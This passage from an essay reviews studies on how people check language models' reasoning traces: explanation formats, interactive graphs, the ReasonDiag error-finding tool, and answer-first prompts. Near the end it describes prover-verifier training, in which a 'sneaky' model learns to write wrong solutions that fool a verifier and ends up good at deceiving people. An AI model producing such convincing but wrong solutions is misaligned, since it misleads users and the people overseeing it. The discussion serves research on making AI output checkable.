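- Reward. People accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one.

The written and highlighted routes contained the same information, so a complete and accurate explanation can still fail to help readers. Reasoning traces are more like the written route, because readers have to match each sentence to some part of the problem.

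These results also suggest why a trace might not help readers much with the coat problem. Checking that 20% of £50 is £10 takes about as long as working out the price, so the trace saves almost no effort. It could save much more on a problem that takes an hour to solve and a minute to check.

But maze routes are unusually easy to judge. Everyone knows that a route can't pass through a wall, whereas a shopper who doesn't know how successive discounts work won't see the mistake in adding 20% and 10%. In the experiments, every wrong answer also came with a visible fault, which real systems can't guarantee.

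### Plain steps or a plan

The form of a written explanation can also affect how easily readers find a mistake. Lim and colleagues compared six forms in a study of 50 people recruited in university classes. GPT-5 answered arithmetic, logic and factual questions under six sets of instructions. The first asked only for an answer, and the second added "Let's think step by step". The other four produced several solutions with a majority vote, a plan followed by its execution, a list of subproblems, or a general template applied to the case.

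For the error-finding task, the researchers planted one error in some solutions, either a wrong calculation or a premise that contradicted what came before. Each participant saw one problem in all six formats, some with an error and some without, and picked the step that contained the error, if there was one. A false alarm means a participant reported an error in a correct solution or couldn't tell whether it had one.

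| Format | Noticed a planted error | Picked the right step, if they picked one | False alarms | Voted most helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 25 of 26 | 15 of 25 (60.0%) | 3 of 24 (12.5%) | 3 |
| Plain step-by-step text | 22 of 24 | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 2 of 26 (7.7%) | 11 |
| Several solutions and a vote | 43 of 46 | 30 of 41 (73.2%) | 13 of 104 (12.5%) | 0 |
| Plan, then execution | 23 of 24 | 12 of 21 (57.1%) | 5 of 26 (19.2%) | 13 |
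| Subproblems | 24 of 26 | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 5 of 24 (20.8%) | 11 |
| Template | 26 of 27 | 12 of 23 (52.2%) | 4 of 23 (17.4%) | 7 |

People noticed that something was wrong about equally often in every format, but how often they could find the wrong step varied. They nearly always found it with plain text, but only a little over half the time with a plan. One possible reason is that a plan mentions each part of the solution twice, once as an intention and once as a calculation, so a reader could identify either as the error.

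By a rough calculation, a gap as large as the one between plain text and a plan would arise by chance about four times in 1,000. But only six solutions in each of these two formats contained a planted error, so one or two mistakes in hard-to-spot places could explain much of the gap in finding the step. The difference in false alarms, two against five, could easily be chance.

Lim and colleagues also conclude that people prefer formats that help them less, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests. The plan got 13 votes and plain text got 11. Across eight more specific questions, such as which format made the solution easiest to trace, plain text got 91 votes and the plan 87. The clearest mismatch between preference and performance was for subproblems, which participants most often chose as the format that made it easiest to see where the reasoning went wrong. They found the faulty step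 slightly more often with plain text, and subproblems had the highest rate of false alarms.

No format made the structure of the reasoning obvious. Participants' agreement on which step was most important was 0.11 for the template, 0.26 for the plan, 0.30 for plain text and 0.37 for several solutions, where 1 is perfect agreement. Across all formats, participants who found the wrong step correctly identified the type of error in only 43 of 109 cases.

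Participants also rated how likely they would be to verify each solution before using it, from 1 (definitely) to 5 (not at all). They said they would be most likely to check the direct answer, which averaged 1.84, while the other formats averaged between 2.30 and 2.64. Showing the working may therefore make people feel less need to check a solution, even though it gives them more to check.

The study has several limits besides its size. The solutions averaged under four steps, and all came from GPT-5. Of the 140 problems the researchers tried, they used only the 27 that GPT-5 solved correctly in all six formats. On the factual questions, they planted errors in only two formats, subproblems and the template, so the scores for these two come from a different mix of tasks than the scores for the other four. This doesn't affect the comparison between plain text and the plan. Each person also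 saw the same problem six times, so they could compare a faulty solution with correct ones, which a chatbot user normally can't do.

### The same steps as a graph

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) changed only how the reasoning steps were displayed, whereas Lim and colleagues also changed what GPT-5 wrote. They used four- to seven-step solutions to school arithmetic problems, taken from a dataset with nine kinds of planted error, such as a wrong calculation, a missing step or a mistaken unit. Each of the 125 participants saw ten solutions in one of four displays, judged whether each solution was correct, and located the error if it wasn't.

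| Display | What the reader sees | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | The whole solution in sentences | 73.5% | 64.7 s |
| Interactive text | One step at a time, with buttons to move back and forth | 80.6% | about 60 s |
| Interactive program | Lines of simple code that define and update each quantity | 82.5% | about 60 s |
| Interactive graph | Quantities as boxes, joined by the operations that connect them | 85.6% | 57.9 s |

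People were therefore more accurate and slightly faster with all three interactive displays. In a graph of the coat problem, a line would run from the £50 box through "less 20%" to a £40 box, then through "less 10%" to £36. If the model had taken the second discount off the original price, the line through "less 10%" would wrongly start at the £50 box. In plain text, the reader has to remember which price "10%" refers to.

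Interaction may not have caused the improvement. The interactive displays also had a short summary of the problem beside the solution and gave each quantity its own colour throughout, both of which a printed page could include. Replacing plain text with any of the three displays accounted for most of the gain, at least seven percentage points, and the three displays differed by only five points. Nine in ten of the solutions in the researchers' pool contained an error, so the accuracy figures are also weak evidence of how often readers saw errors in correct solutions.

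The two studies seem to disagree about whether structure helps because they tested different things. A plan adds sentences that the reader has to check against the solution, while the graph rearranges the existing steps. Zhou and colleagues started from solutions whose facts, steps and errors were already labelled. Outside the laboratory, a chatbot would need a model to find and draw the links, and that model could hide errors. For example, if the solution mistakenly took 10% off £50 instead of £40, but the model drew the link from £40, the reader would not see the mistake.

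### Traces with hundreds of sentences

Four plain steps are easy to check partly because a reader can keep them all in mind. Much longer traces raise other problems, according to a survey in *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked nine experienced users of reasoning models to read a trace with errors, find the faulty steps and say what caused them.

Several readers complained that the trace was too long and had no summary. Four of the nine couldn't connect premises to conclusions because the model corrected itself, tried different branches or went back to change earlier steps. Readers looked for mistakes in different places. One started with the plan, another looked for key assumptions and results, and a third watched for repetition as a sign that the model was struggling. Some left the trace and searched the web.

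Plain text may be the best format for a solution of a few steps but a poor one for a much longer trace, because the time needed to check it can grow so much. Zhou's participants spent 64.7 seconds on a plain-text solution of four to seven steps, or about 12 seconds a step. The 13 traces that Chen, Sritharan and colleagues used to test their software averaged 156 sentences, about 90 of which made a checkable claim. At 12 seconds each, checking those claims would take roughly 18 minutes. It could well take longer, since the premise for a claim may be a hundred sentences back.

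Chen, Sritharan and colleagues built a system called ReasonDiag to reduce this work. It processes a trace as follows:

1. It splits the trace into sentences, labels the role of each (such as planning, calculating or expressing doubt), and uses a language model to work out which earlier sentences each claim depends on.
2. It searches the web for evidence for and against factual claims.
3. It translates each inference into logical formulas, and uses a program called Z3 to test whether the conclusion follows from its premises.
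4. It marks suspected errors in red and draws lines from them to the later steps that rely on them.

The reader sees an overview of the whole trace, a summary of each part, and the original text. A mathematics student used the system to check a 97-step calculation. She clicked on the final answer and followed a red line back to its source. The model had written that it needed to borrow one from the thousands column but had not reduced that digit. Another participant, who examined a question about baseball statistics, found a figure that the model had introduced with "but I'm not sure" and later treated as established, without any new evidence.

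Following these links backwards from the final answer could save readers a lot of effort, because they can ignore steps that don't lead to it. In the traces that Lee, Agarwal and colleagues annotated, nearly 80% of the incorrect steps led to no answer.

ReasonDiag's automatic error detector is much less reliable than its display might suggest. In the 13 test traces, it found an average of 80.1% of the errors, but only 30.6% of the sentences it flagged were wrong. Asking GPT-5 to judge each sentence found fewer errors (65.8%), but a larger share of its flags were correct (43.2%). In four of the traces, more than 90% of ReasonDiag's flags were mistaken. In two of those, this was mainly because it misjudged one early step and then flagged many of the steps that followed.

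The researchers chose to catch more errors at the risk of more false alarms, reasoning that a reader can dismiss a false alarm faster than search a whole trace. That is reasonable if readers check the flags. But the flags also come from an AI system, and people who accept wrong answers without checking them may accept wrong flags too.

Sixteen people from a range of subjects tried the system on two traces and rated it highly, with an average of 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors. Nobody did the same tasks with plain text, so these ratings don't show that it helped them find more errors. One participant said that working out why a step was wrong still took a "fair amount of reasoning", and another said that with many crossing lines it became impossible to tell which steps were connected. The system works best with a raw trace, which the main commercial providers withhold. It can analyse a summary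 if the summary is detailed enough, but the errors it finds there may not match those in the trace.

### Answering before seeing the reasoning

All of these displays reduce the effort of checking. Another approach is to make it harder to accept an answer without thinking. A chatbot could prompt the shopper to work out the coat's price before it shows its own answer. If she gets £36 and the chatbot then shows £35, she knows at least one answer is wrong, and she can compare her steps with the chatbot's.

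Such interventions, which psychologists call cognitive forcing functions, include asking people to decide first and making them wait for an explanation. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), and participants performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. According to a summary by Vasconcelos and colleagues, the interventions reduced people's reliance on correct recommendations as well as wrong ones.

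So the method has at least two drawbacks. People reject some good advice, and they have to do work that they may have turned to the AI system to avoid. Fok and Weld similarly argue that forcing people to think can raise accuracy but take more time and effort and leave them less satisfied. They suggest that easy-to-verify explanations would make the extra thinking less of a burden. A milder option is to show arguments for and against an answer, as Palod and colleagues did, so that readers make the decision without having to work out a full solution themselves.

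There is little direct evidence on whether deciding on an answer first helps people check a language model's reasoning. Sun and colleagues found no significant difference when the reasoning appeared after a delay, but a delay doesn't require anyone to commit to an answer. In the headline experiment by Danry and colleagues, people committed to a rating first, and wrong feedback still swayed them. It might have swayed them more if they had seen it before rating, but the experiment had no group that did.

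The benefit also depends on what the person knows. Someone who believes that discounts can be added together will write down £35, see the chatbot give the same wrong price, and probably feel more certain. Someone who can't attempt the problem can only guess. Asking people to answer first therefore works much better for tasks they could do themselves but might be tempted to skip, such as a doctor reading a routine scan, than for questions beyond their knowledge.

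A developer could ask users for less than a full answer. Before opening the trace, the shopper might write down only what the second discount applies to. That takes a few seconds and directs her to the step where the two methods differ. No experiment covered here has tested this, and the system would have to identify in advance which step is likely to go wrong.

### Training models to write checkable solutions

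Developers can train a model to write solutions that are easier to check, rather than changing how the solutions are displayed. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI did this for school arithmetic in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), because rewarding a model only for correct answers had made its solutions harder for people to follow.

Their method uses a strong model to write solutions and a much weaker one to check them, over several rounds:

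1. The weak model, or verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. The strong model learns to play a "helpful" role, in which it earns rewards for correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
3. It also learns a "sneaky" role, in which it earns rewards for wrong solutions that the verifier accepts.
4. The verifier trains again on the new solutions, including the deceptive ones.

The sneaky role stops the verifier from accepting solutions just because they look tidy. As training progressed, people with limited time judged the helpful solutions more accurately. This matters because the verifier was a weak language model, and text that was easy for it to check might not have been easy for a person.

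The main drawback is that the helpful model solved fewer problems than a model trained only to get the right answer, a loss the researchers call a legibility tax. The method also produces a model that is good at deceiving people, who became less accurate at judging its sneaky solutions as training went on. A developer would have to keep that model away from users.

Later work, such as *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, also uses weaker models as readers, so it can't show whether people would find the traces easier to check.

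Developers could avoid the loss of accuracy by letting the strong model solve the problem in any way and training a second model to rewrite the solution for readers. The rewritten version might then differ from the reasoning that produced the answer, as a summary can. That difference matters less for checking the price of one coat than for predicting how the model will price the next one.

This kind of training also needs problems with known answers, so that the developer can tell the verifier which solutions are correct. School arithmetic has known answers, but it may take months to learn whether a diagnosis or forecast was correct, if anyone ever does. The developer might then have to rely on human approval, which would reward solutions that convince the reader, whether or not they are right.
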